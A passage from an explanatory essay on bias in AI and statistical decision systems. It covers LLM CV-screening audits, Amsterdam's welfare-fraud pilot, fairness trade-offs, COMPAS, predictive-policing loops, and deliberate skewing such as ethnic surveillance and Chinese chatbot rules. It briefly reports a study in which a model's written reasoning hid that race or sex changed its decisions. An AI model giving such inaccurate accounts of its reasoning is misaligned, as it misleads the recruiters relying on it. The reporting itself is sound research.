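v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

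where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v already lies along u. They did the same for gender. The remaining gaps in interview rates were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The method requires access to a model's internal numbers, so an employer who only rents a model from a developer can't use it.

Deleting an attribute from the records also makes bias harder to find. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare Black and White patients only because the hospital had recorded race. It is usually better to keep the attribute for testing and withhold it from the model.

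### Language models that read CVs

The paired test that suits a tool like Amazon's is now a standard way to study language models as recruiters. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models, each on 24,024 pairs of profiles for real entry-level vacancies. The profiles in a pair differed only in the name, which was distinctively Black or distinctively White, and the model had to answer yes or no to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, said yes to candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often, slightly more than the 1.6-point within-employer gap in the experiment with 83,000 applications. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

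Gao and colleagues see a change between generations of models, but the older generation in their study consists of a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which another team found to favour women. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes that team's experiment, in which five models scored about 361,000 fictitious CVs from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave women about 0.45 points more than equally qualified men. Compared with White men, it gave Black women 0.38 points more and Black men 0.30 points less. If an employer took forward everyone who scored at least 80, these differences would raise a Black woman's chances by 1.7 percentage points and lower a Black man's by 1.4. An audit of race alone would have missed most of this, because with equal numbers of men and women, Black applicants scored only about 0.07 points below White ones.

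*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* mentions two studies that tested the same model version, ChatGPT 3.5-0613, as a CV screener. One found extensive gender and racial bias, and the other found none.

Part of the explanation is probably that researchers ask the models for different things. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, for men and women from six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and prompt, the men's versions received the higher average estimate, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent. The women's versions also used softer descriptions, such as "understanding" where a man's might have "technical", so this comparison does not isolate gender. The researchers separated the two influences in a further test on 300 CVs. Where name, title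 and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. A model could therefore favour a woman for an interview and still suggest paying her less.

The amount of bias also depends on context. Karvonen and Marks found very little in simple tests where the model was instructed not to discriminate. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from the description made little difference. The researchers also examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex. Its written reasoning never mentioned either, so a recruiter reading it would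 not have noticed the bias.

The wording of a job advert can reverse the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a test of six models whose weights anyone can download. In that test, adverts in assertive language lowered female candidates' scores, and adverts with coded exclusionary language lowered non-White candidates' scores by much more.

The newer biases may not come from unchecked data. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found a slight preference for women and non-White candidates, and suspect that it comes from later training meant to correct bias. If so, the models acquired this preference through overcorrection rather than inheriting it from the web. The hypothesis fits the results of Gao's team, but testing it would require comparing the same model before and after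 that training.

All these experiments use artificial applications. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 3.4 million real applicants to 156 employers, all of which used algorithms from one vendor. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) identifies the vendor as pymetrics, whose algorithms scored assessments that applicants took. About 26 percent of applications from Black people and 15 percent of those from Asian people went to positions where the algorithm disadvantaged their group enough to meet the standard in American employment law.

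Earlier audits had found little disparity, but they pooled all the positions, which can hide it. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each of two jobs. The algorithm passes 60 Black and 40 White applicants for one job, and 40 Black and 60 White applicants for the other. It passes 100 from each group overall, so a pooled audit finds no disparity. Even for a single job, unequal pass rates don't prove that the algorithm treats equally qualified applicants differently, because real applicants may differ in their qualifications. Tests with paired CVs can prove this, but only for invented applicants and the particular prompt and model tested.

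Audits, like training data, can go out of date. In tests by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's models favoured White names in 2023, Black names in 2024 and neither in 2026. An employer can learn little from an old audit if its vendor has since switched models.

### Amsterdam's attempt at repair

Developers can find a bias without knowing how to remove it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Position* that after Google Photos labelled Black people as apes, Google spent years trying to fix the fault and finally disabled primate recognition altogether. Amsterdam tried to repair its welfare-fraud model and then tested the repair on live applications.

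The city checked its model far more thoroughly than Rotterdam had. It focused on the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. It ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged more non-Dutch than Dutch applicants per 1,000, and it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

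The model had not simply copied the mistakes of the caseworkers whose files it learned from, because theirs were different. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and apparently less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones.

The city responded by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the files are labelled "investigation worthy", but only 40 of 100 Western applicants are. If each of the 60 counts as 50/60 of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western applicants as 50/40, the label applies to exactly half of the weighted non-Western group. Doing the reverse for Western applicants brings them to half as well, and nationality no longer predicts the label. Amsterdam's weights worked in this direction. On the 2021–22 applications, the reweighted model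 wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. The city did not try to correct other differences, and full-time parents were now at an even greater disadvantage compared with other applicants.

From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It was also hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. In late November 2023 the city announced it would shelve the pilot.

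Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The people who applied in summer 2023 may have differed from those in the earlier data, or the new weights may have been too strong for them. Chance could also have had a larger effect because the pilot covered only three months of applications. The published totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the totals have other weaknesses. The city ran the journalists' tests itself, for privacy reasons, and could not fully reproduce its earlier results. The model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there were no caseworker decisions from the same period to compare it with.

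The pilot is strong evidence that examining and correcting the data is not enough. Amsterdam measured bias by nationality, corrected for it and measured it again before the launch, yet the bias reversed in the pilot. The city corrected for only one characteristic and judged success by one measure, which may explain the result for women, a group it had not tried to protect, but not the reversal for nationality. If a reasonable check could not have predicted that reversal, the bias in the pilot was no longer unexamined, even if it came from the data.

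Amsterdam discovered the new bias only because it kept counting errors by group after the launch, and it stopped the harm by ending the pilot within months. Rotterdam used its model for years without ever running such a test. Amsterdam's experience is also a reason for caution about the 84 percent reduction in bias in the American health software. The researchers and the manufacturer measured that reduction on existing records, and Amsterdam's repair had also looked successful at that stage.

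## Errors that accurate data do not remove

Suppose a city succeeds where Amsterdam failed, with accurate records, caseworkers who judge every group alike, and a label that captures exactly what the city wants to know. Its system can still make mistakes, and it may flag honest people three times as often in one district as in another. This can happen because the trait is rare, because reasonable standards of fairness conflict, because models exaggerate the patterns they learn, or because a system's output determines which records the next version is trained on.

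### Looking for a rare trait

A test for a rare trait, such as planning a violent attack, might be right 99 percent of the time both for people who have the trait and for people who don't. If an agency runs it on 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 have the trait, the test flags 990 of those 1,000. It also flags 1 percent of the other 999,000, or 9,990 innocent people. Only about 9 percent of the 10,980 people flagged have the trait, even though the data are accurate and the test performs as promised.

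In general, if p is the base rate,

precision = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate).

Here p is 0.001, so 999 people lack the trait for every person who has it, and a small error rate among those 999 produces far more false flags than correct ones. If 10 percent of the population had the trait, 92 percent of the same test's flags would be correct.

For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent with no loss of recall. Adding a second test is often easier. If the agency retested everyone it had flagged with another test that is right 99 percent of the time, 980 people who have the trait and about 100 who don't would remain flagged. But this assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated. Two programs that read the same bank records may both wrongly flag the same odd but innocent payment, and then the second test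 would clear few people.

The same arithmetic applies when American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool from the company Northpointe that scores defendants on their risk of committing new crimes. In 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years. It found that 61 percent of the tool's predictions of a new crime were right, but only 20 percent of its predictions of a violent one. The violence score was no worse at ranking people, putting two defendants in the right order 65 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the general score. But violence was much rarer. In the samples ProPublica used to study the two scores, 46 percent of defendants committed a new crime of any kind and 16 percent committed a violent one.

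### When standards of fairness conflict

Rarity also matters when a trait is rarer in one group than in another. In another version of the benefits office example, the office still flags 500 claimants in district A and 1,500 in district B, but its records are accurate and fraud really is more common in B. Its system is also better than before, because it can distinguish between claimants within a district instead of picking them at random.

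| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Frauds (base rate) | 250 (2.5%) | 750 (7.5%) |
| Flagged | 500 | 1,500 |
| Flagged rightly | 200 | 600 |
| Flagged wrongly | 300 | 900 |
| Precision | 40% | 40% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 3.1% | 9.7% |

Although precision and recall are the same in both districts, an honest claimant in B is more than three times as likely to be investigated as one in A.

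The gap follows from the definitions. Among N claimants, the system rightly flags N × p × recall people. For every right flag there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the N × (1 − p) honest claimants gives

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall.

For A, this is 0.025/0.975 × 0.6/0.4 × 0.8, or 3.1 percent. For B, it is 0.075/0.925 × 0.6/0.4 × 0.8, or 9.7 percent. The calculations differ only in the first factor, the odds that a claimant commits fraud.

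Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this formula to prove a general result. If a tool has the same precision for two groups whose base rates differ, it can't also have both the same false positive rate and the same recall for them. (The formula leaves a trivial way out for a tool that never flags anyone wrongly, since its false positive rate is zero in every group.)

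Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.3, 30 percent have the trait.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the trait receive the same average score in both groups.
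- Balance for the positive class: people with the trait receive the same average score in both groups.

A system can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction. Coming close to all three also requires coming close to one of those two situations.

The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people without the trait and y the average score of people with it. The two balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the trait. Dividing by the size of the group gives (1 − p)x + py = p, or

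x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

If p differs between the groups, the same x and y can satisfy this equation for both groups only when x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction. The argument does not depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies to a judge's estimates as much as to a program's.

The public dispute over COMPAS arose from this conflict. The tool gives scores from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated anything above 4 as a flag. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS flagged 45 percent of the Black ones and 23 percent of the White ones. Among those who did, it failed to flag 28 percent of the Black ones and 48 percent of the White ones. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that its flags were about equally reliable for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp argued in *False Positives, False Negatives,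 and False Analyses* that a given score meant the same risk for a Black defendant as for a White one. ProPublica's opponents were defending the tool's precision and calibration, which are compatible with the gap in error rates that ProPublica found.

ProPublica's counts show how much of that gap comes from the base rates. Multiplying the three ratios in the middle rows of the table gives the ratio in the last row.

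| | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% | |
| p/(1 − p) | 1.06 | 0.65 | 1.63 |
| (1 − precision)/precision | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Recall | 72.0% | 52.3% | 1.38 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | 1.91 |

If precision and recall had been equal across groups, Black defendants' false positive rate would still have been 1.63 times as high. Slightly better precision for Black defendants reduced the gap, and higher recall widened it. Applying one threshold to a group with more high scores usually raises recall for that group.

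It is doubtful that the COMPAS data were accurate in the sense that a system effect requires. Chouldechova points out that they recorded new arrests, not new offences. In the statistics she cites, American police solved only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If the police catch Black offenders more often than White ones, the true base rates are closer together than the recorded ones, and some of the disparity is inherited bias. ProPublica's two-year dataset also contained a mistake. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that it put the reoffending rate at 45.1 percent instead of 36.2 percent. Correcting this changes the precision figures but barely affects the false positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

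COMPAS's high-risk rating also overstated women's risk relative to men's. Of the women it rated high risk, 47.5 percent reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of the men. No theorem prevents correcting this disparity, and Northpointe offered a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use.

### When models exaggerate a pattern

The systems described so far reflected real differences between groups, but a model can also exaggerate the differences in its data. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) measured this in software that labels photographs with an activity and the person doing it. For each activity, they compared the shares of men and women in the training photographs with the shares in the model's labels for new photographs from the same collection. Men were 33 percent of the people cooking in the training photographs but only 16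 percent in the model's labels. Across 212 activities, the majority sex's share rose by an average of 5 percentage points, and by 7.2 points where it had been above 70 percent.

Training a model for accuracy encourages it to exaggerate imbalances in its data. If a photograph of a cook gives no clue to the person's sex, "woman" is the best guess because it is right 67 percent of the time. A model that guessed "man" for a random third of such photographs would reproduce the true proportions but be right only about 56 percent of the time. Suppose the cook's sex is obvious in half of the photographs and the model answers "woman" for the rest. The share of cooks labelled as men then falls from 33 to 16.5 percent, close to the measured figure. A recruiter's tool that sorted unclear CVs into "nurse" and "doctor" in this way would send women towards nursing more often than past employers had.

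Theoretical work has found other causes of the same result. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, show that standard training can produce a model that learns little beyond the majority's traits when one group is larger and the groups also differ in how much they vary. They also calculate a minimum for the extra training needed to correct this. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) predicts that amplification can occur even when groups are equally large and the data contain no misleading correlations. In that theory, models with more adjustable numbers than training examples amplify bias more the longer they train, while smaller models can reduce it. According to a summary by Biderman and colleagues, Hall and colleagues found amplification mainly where the model could recognise a person's group more easily than the thing it was meant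 to classify.

Measuring amplification in image generators is harder, because it requires a fair comparison with the training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written prompts. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures of an occupation and T the percentage in the training pictures, they define amplification as

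|G − 50| − |T − 50|.

Women made up 25 percent of the engineers in the training pictures but only 10 percent of those the model generated, an amplification of 15 percentage points. However, many training captions mention a person's sex, especially when it is unusual for the job. Captions specified the sex of 68 percent of female mechanics but only 30 percent of male ones. The researchers' prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", did not mention sex. Among training pictures of engineers whose captions also did not mention it, 10 percent showed women, so on that comparison the model did not amplify the imbalance.

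Seshadri and colleagues compared generated pictures for 62 occupations with all the training pictures of each occupation and found an average amplification of 12.57 points. Amplification fell to 8.66 points when they excluded training pictures whose captions mentioned sex, and to 4.35 when they also chose captions worded like the prompts. Much of the apparent amplification therefore came from the choice of training pictures for the comparison, though some remained.

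Many recent studies compare generated images with workforce statistics instead. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports that four versions of Stable Diffusion showed women 20 to 31 percentage points less often, on average, than American workforce statistics would suggest. Women are 48 percent of American scientists but made up 1 to 18 percent of the generated ones. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that image generators exaggerated the share of men in stereotypically male jobs, while their pictures of stereotypically female jobs roughly matched labour statistics. These disparities are real, but comparisons with the workforce can't show whether the model exaggerated an imbalance in its training pictures or inherited the disparity by faithfully copying a skewed collection.

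Evidence also suggests that AI systems do not simply copy the patterns in their training data. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined systems that translate speech into languages where many words have masculine and feminine forms. The training data leaned masculine overall, but none of the systems closely followed the form that was more common for each word. Correcting the data word by word might therefore not give trainers the balance they want.

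### When predictions shape the records

Predictive policing can create the same kind of loop as the benefits office's uneven checks when officers find most crime where a program keeps sending them. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed this loop in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) using an urn model, a standard tool in probability theory.

Suppose one officer patrols either neighbourhood A or neighbourhood B each day. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the police draw a ball, put it back, and send the officer to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, the police add another ball of the same colour. A visit to either neighbourhood is equally likely to uncover a crime, and every record is true.

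If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the first new crime is equally likely to come from A or B. Days on which the officer finds nothing don't matter, because they leave the urn unchanged. If the first crime comes from A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the next recorded crime has a two-in-three chance of coming from A. If it does, the chance rises to three in four. The probability that the first three crimes all come from A is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4. It would be 1/8 if the officer tossed a fair coin each morning instead.

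| Of the first three recorded crimes, number in A | Patrols follow the records | Officer tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

With the coin, the records approach an even split as they accumulate. With the urn, the split also settles down, but early luck determines the level, and every level from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. Half of all cities that began this way would end up sending more than three-quarters of their patrols to one of two identical neighbourhoods.

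The longer a city's existing records, the more the outcome depends on them and the less it depends on luck. Ensign and colleagues show that the final share follows a beta distribution, a standard probability curve whose shape here depends only on the starting numbers of balls. If the urn starts with 100 records from A and 300 from B, B's final share will very probably lie between 70 and 80 percent. The new records never correct the old imbalance, even though each one is true.

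If crime rates differ even slightly, the model's outcome is more extreme. Suppose a visit uncovers a crime 10 percent of the time in A and 11 percent of the time in B. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of patrols eventually approaches 100 percent, although B has only 52 percent of the crime. This can take a very long time. In this urn, B's records grow roughly as the 1.1th power of A's, so a city starting from an even split would typically need billions of records before B received 90 percent of the patrols. The process is faster if the gap in crime rates is larger, or if the system discards old records and so gives new ones more weight.

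Both conditions held in the researchers' simulation of two areas of Oakland, California. The areas started with 609 and 379 recorded incidents, and their daily rates, estimated from drug use, were 3.69 and 2.82. Each ball also had a 1 percent chance of disappearing every round. In proportion to those rates, the busier area should have received 56.7 percent of patrols, but its share approached 100 percent over 1,000 simulated days. Kristian Lum and William Isaac had earlier simulated PredPol, a commercial policing program, with Oakland data and found that it kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods. These simulations show how a feedback loop can work, but they don't establish how any police force behaved. Ensign and colleagues' simulation may also understate the problem, because it assumes that officers find crime at its true rate, whereas officers in a supposed trouble spot may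 search harder.

### How much of this is inherent?

When base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, a system cannot meet every fairness standard, but people still choose which one it fails. Calling the resulting errors inherent can obscure that choice. The benefits office could keep its system, drop some of B's flags at random, add random flags in A, or abandon prediction and hold a lottery for its 2,000 investigations.

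| Policy | Flags (A / B) | Precision (A / B) | Recall (A / B) | False positive rate (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the system | 500 / 1,500 | 40% / 40% | 80% / 80% | 3.1% / 9.7% |
| Drop flags in B | 500 / 474 | 40% / 40% | 80% / 25% | 3.1% / 3.1% |
| Add flags in A | 1,152 / 1,500 | 18% / 40% | 81% / 80% | 9.7% / 9.7% |
| Hold a lottery | 1,000 / 1,000 | 2.5% / 7.5% | 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% |

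Dropping flags in B spares honest people there but leaves most of the fraud undetected. Adding flags in A achieves equality by investigating about 650 more honest people, and it helps nobody in B. Even the lottery violates a standard, because its flags are right three times as often in B. It would also find 100 frauds instead of 800, and leave an honest claimant in B slightly worse off than under the original system. To spare honest people in B without losing the other benefits, the office needs better prediction. Otherwise, it can carry out fewer investigations and accept more fraud.

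Chouldechova finds that, for COMPAS, keeping precision equal while reducing Black defendants' false positive rate to the White level would mean missing about 70 percent of Black reoffenders. She suggests that it may sometimes be better to let precision differ, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if scores are not calibrated, and the same score means a higher risk in one group than in another, an official who knows this has a reason to treat people with that score differently according to their group.

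The base rates depend partly on what the office labels as fraud. If it counts honest mistakes, as Rotterdam did, a district where many people struggle with the forms will have a higher base rate. Counting only deliberate deception might bring the two districts' rates closer together, which would reduce the conflict.

The base rate of a rare trait and the test's error rates determine what share of flags will be wrong, on average. But an agency can change the base rate among the people it tests by choosing whom to test. Suppose other evidence let it narrow the million people down to 10,000, of whom 500 had the trait. The same test would flag 495 people rightly and 95 wrongly, so 84 percent of its flags would be correct instead of 9 percent. However, the agency would never test the other 500 people with the trait. It could also raise the threshold for a flag, which would usually spare innocent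 people but miss more of those it was looking for. Neither choice eliminates false positives, but the agency decides how many to accept.

The case that amplification is inherent is much weaker. Zhao and colleagues reduced it by 40.5 percent in the software that labelled activities, with almost no loss of accuracy, by requiring the model's labels as a whole to stay near the proportions in the training data. But men's share of the cooks rose only from 16 to 20 percent, well short of the 33 percent in the training data. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, challenge the view that amplification is a fixed property of image generators. They left the trained models unchanged and varied only the settings used to produce pictures, such as how much randomness to add during generation. Some settings amplified bias and others reduced it. However, Biderman and colleagues note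 that giving the training data the desired share of women in a profession doesn't make a model generate that share, and that no known training method does.

Feedback loops arise when police use crime records to decide where to patrol and then update those records with what the patrols find. To weaken the loop, police could also give weight to crimes that residents report, which don't depend on where officers go. In the example with rates of 10 and 11 percent, giving reports and discoveries equal weight would leave A with 46.4 percent of patrols, close to its 47.6 percent share of crime, if residents report crime at its true rate.

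Ensign and colleagues also propose discarding some of the discovered crimes before the program learns from them. If 90 percent of patrols go to A and 10 percent to B, the police keep in the data only one in ten of the crimes they discover in A, but nine in ten of those they discover in B. The extra patrols in A no longer inflate its record, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. In the urn simulations, this correction brought patrols back in line with the true crime rates. It might fail if officers search harder in one neighbourhood, because it adjusts only for how often they visit.

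People also decide what happens after a system flags someone. Chouldechova's analysis concerns penalties, but some American risk scores are used to direct support to people likely to reoffend. If Broward County had used COMPAS to offer drug treatment, a false positive would have meant an unneeded place on a programme, and a missed reoffender would have gone without help. White reoffenders would then have had the stronger complaint, because the tool missed 48 percent of them and 28 percent of Black reoffenders.

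## Deliberate manipulation by those who train the system

A benefits office steers its system on purpose whether it drops flags in district B to spare honest people there or adds flags because its managers dislike the residents. Steering alone can't make adding those flags wrong, because all training steers a system. Developers fine-tune a model to make it behave differently from how the raw data would make it behave.

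The earlier definition of manipulation covers both the managers who dislike B and Google's decision to show more women in its image results for "CEO". People who accuse a trainer of manipulation usually mean something narrower. They may mean that the trainer hid what it was doing, that the system departs from its declared purpose, or that it works against the people it affects.

### What turns steering into manipulation

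Secrecy alone is a poor test of manipulation. A developer might train a chatbot to refuse questions about making nerve gas, and announce the policy but not the exact filters, because a full description would help people get round them. DWP likewise let the IMA see material about its fraud model that it does not show to claimants. A trainer can have an honest reason to withhold details, but hiding the aim is more suspicious. One way to tell honest secrecy from manipulation is to ask whether the measure would still work if the trainer published the reason for it, as the chatbot's refusals would.

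A lender would fail that test if it said its model predicts repayment, but its managers had secretly chosen the training data so that few members of a minority would get loans. Almost everyone would readily call this manipulation. The managers could not publish their reason without inviting lawsuits. The model would also depart from its declared purpose and plainly work against the people it turned away who would have repaid.

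Openly declared political values are harder to judge. If a political party releases a chatbot that argues for its programme, and tells users so on the opening screen, the answers are deliberately slanted but mislead nobody, and users can choose another chatbot. If the party sold the same model to schools as a neutral tutor, it would be hiding its aim and departing from the declared purpose. If a government openly required every chatbot in the country to favour its views, it would be doing neither, but users would have no alternative.

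Harm to the people affected therefore has to count too, although it is hard to use as a test. A fraud screen disadvantages fraudsters, and the chatbot's refusals disadvantage would-be poisoners. The test makes sense only if harm means a disadvantage that no legitimate purpose requires, and people disagree about which purposes are legitimate.

| | Hides its aim | Departs from declared purpose | Needless disadvantage to people |
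|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that refuses to help make nerve gas | No, only the details | No | No |
| Party's chatbot that declares its views | No | No | Little, if users can go elsewhere |
| Same chatbot, sold as a neutral tutor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lender that avoids a minority | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Police camera built to flag a minority | Not from the police | No | Yes |

The camera and the lender are examples of two kinds of manipulation that need different evidence. In open targeting, whoever orders the system knowingly asks for one that picks out a group. In covert skew, the trainer hides the aim behind another purpose.

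### When the group is the specification

The best-known documents on open targeting concern the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in north-west China. *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020), by the surveillance research organisation IPVM, describes a confidential test report, dated January 2018, that IPVM found on Huawei's European website. Huawei had provided cameras, servers and a cloud platform, and Megvii, one of China's largest face recognition companies, had provided the software. The report lists dozens of "basic functions" that Huawei had verified, including a "Uyghur alert". Megvii's software passed that test and another for determining ethnicity from a face. IPVM shared the document with The Washington Post, whose article *Huawei tested AI software that could recognize Uighur minorities and alert police* (2020) reported that the system could send the alarms to the authorities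 automatically.

Huawei deleted the document after IPVM asked about it. The company said this was "simply a test" without real-world application. It later said that it does not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group, and that it was investigating. Megvii said that its products "are not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups", but would not discuss the document on the record. China's Foreign Ministry called the report "purely slander".

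Huawei's statement that nobody had used the software is compatible with the document, which mentions no deployment. Megvii's denial is much harder to reconcile with an alarm named after an ethnic group. IPVM had also identified a dozen Chinese police departments that used software to detect whether a face is Uyghur, and reported that the country's three largest security camera makers all offered it.

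The usual fixes for bias would make such a system more harmful. If it often missed Uyghur faces, a trainer could add more photographs of Uyghurs, and the police would then find more Uyghurs.

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes the same problem with language. It found that the Chinese government is developing, and in some cases already testing, language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Their stated purpose is to monitor and control what people communicate in those languages in text, audio and video. DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle these languages too poorly for this because such small markets don't repay the expense, so the state is paying for the work. A language that is scarce in training data usually gets its speakers worse service, but here the scarcity also gave them some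 accidental protection. The study also reports that China wants to use the technology on members of these groups in other countries. Because it describes models being developed and tested rather than used, it establishes more about intention than about how many people the models have singled out so far.

Companies have also built products that openly let advertisers choose which groups to target. Katyal recounts that Facebook sorted users by "ethnic affinity" and let advertisers exclude some of these groups from seeing an advert. Facebook at first defended the categories as a way to show people more relevant adverts, but three months later removed them for housing, credit and employment. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union complained that another Facebook tool let employers show adverts for jobs such as roofing and driving only to men. The advertisers knew whom they were excluding,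 but a woman who never saw the advert had no way of knowing she had missed it.

### Masking

An employer who wants to discriminate but can't do so openly might try to make the result look accidental. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the American agency that enforces employment discrimination law, calls this masking. The employer deliberately looks for innocuous-seeming information that reliably reveals a characteristic the law forbids it to use, and then bases its hiring on that information. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) adds that a prejudiced trainer could also skew the training data. As an example, it cites the American retailer Target, which predicted from customers' purchases which of them were pregnant, in order to send them advertising. Another organisation could use such a prediction to turn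 pregnant women away, and they would struggle to find out why.

Masking is possible because someone who wants a biased system can create one in almost any of the ways that bias arises by accident. A manufacturer of health software that wanted to keep Black patients out of the programmes could also have chosen cost as its label, and the scores would have been the same. There is no sign that the real manufacturer had that motive, but no one could tell from the scores alone.

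Masking hides the trainer's motive, but anyone who counts errors by group or sends in paired CVs can still detect the result, because those tests don't depend on the trainer's intent. Masking therefore protects a prejudiced employer best where nobody runs such tests or where the law requires proof of intent.

Some motives also leave traces. A trainer that pursues a hidden aim may have to accept a system that is worse at its declared task. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) points out that an auditor who knows the outcome a firm wanted to predict, the inputs and the training data could rerun the training and see whether a significantly more accurate model comes out. Suppose the lender makes 1,000 loans and 80 borrowers default, while the auditor's model, choosing 1,000 from the same applicants, would have had about 50 defaults. The lender has then accepted 30 bad loans for the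 sake of something other than repayment, or through incompetence. (The auditor can only estimate the 50, because nobody knows whether the people whom the lender rejected would have repaid.)

This check fails if the skew is in the training data. The benefits office's trainer had deleted district B's cleared cases from the training file. An auditor who retrained the system on that file would get the same skewed fraud rates and conclude that the office had trained it properly. To discover the deletion, the auditor would need the original files or a fresh sample.

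Barocas and Selbst consider masking technically possible but less urgent than unintentional discrimination, because employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from a complicated and costly way of hiding it. The argument was plausible in 2015, when few employers had hiring models, but it is weaker for an employer who already uses one and can notice a convenient bias and leave it in place without building anything. The shortage of known cases doesn't show that masking is rare, because successful masking looks like an oversight. A police force that wants a Uyghur alarm, by contrast, has to order one, which leaves specifications and test reports that others can find.

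### A skew that the law requires

Chinese law requires developers to manipulate their chatbots, though they may have no wish of their own to do so. The main regulation is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* of 2023. Wang (2026) explains in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that it requires providers and users to "adhere to core socialist values". They must also prevent content that, among other things, incites subversion of state power, damages the national image or undermines national unity. In practice, developers have to keep politically sensitive material out of the training data and filter the model's output.

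A provider must also satisfy the authorities before the public can use its model. Ryan and colleagues describe a system of government-run security assessments and algorithm registration that keeps politically unacceptable models from ever being released. A national standard issued in 2025 turns the political duties into numbers:

- Providers must exclude any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the material is "illegal or undesirable".
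- They must check at least 4,000 items from each body of training data by hand, and at least 96 percent must pass.
- They must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 categories of risk. In a random test of 1,000 questions, at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on forbidden subjects, but fewer than 5 percent of those on permitted ones.

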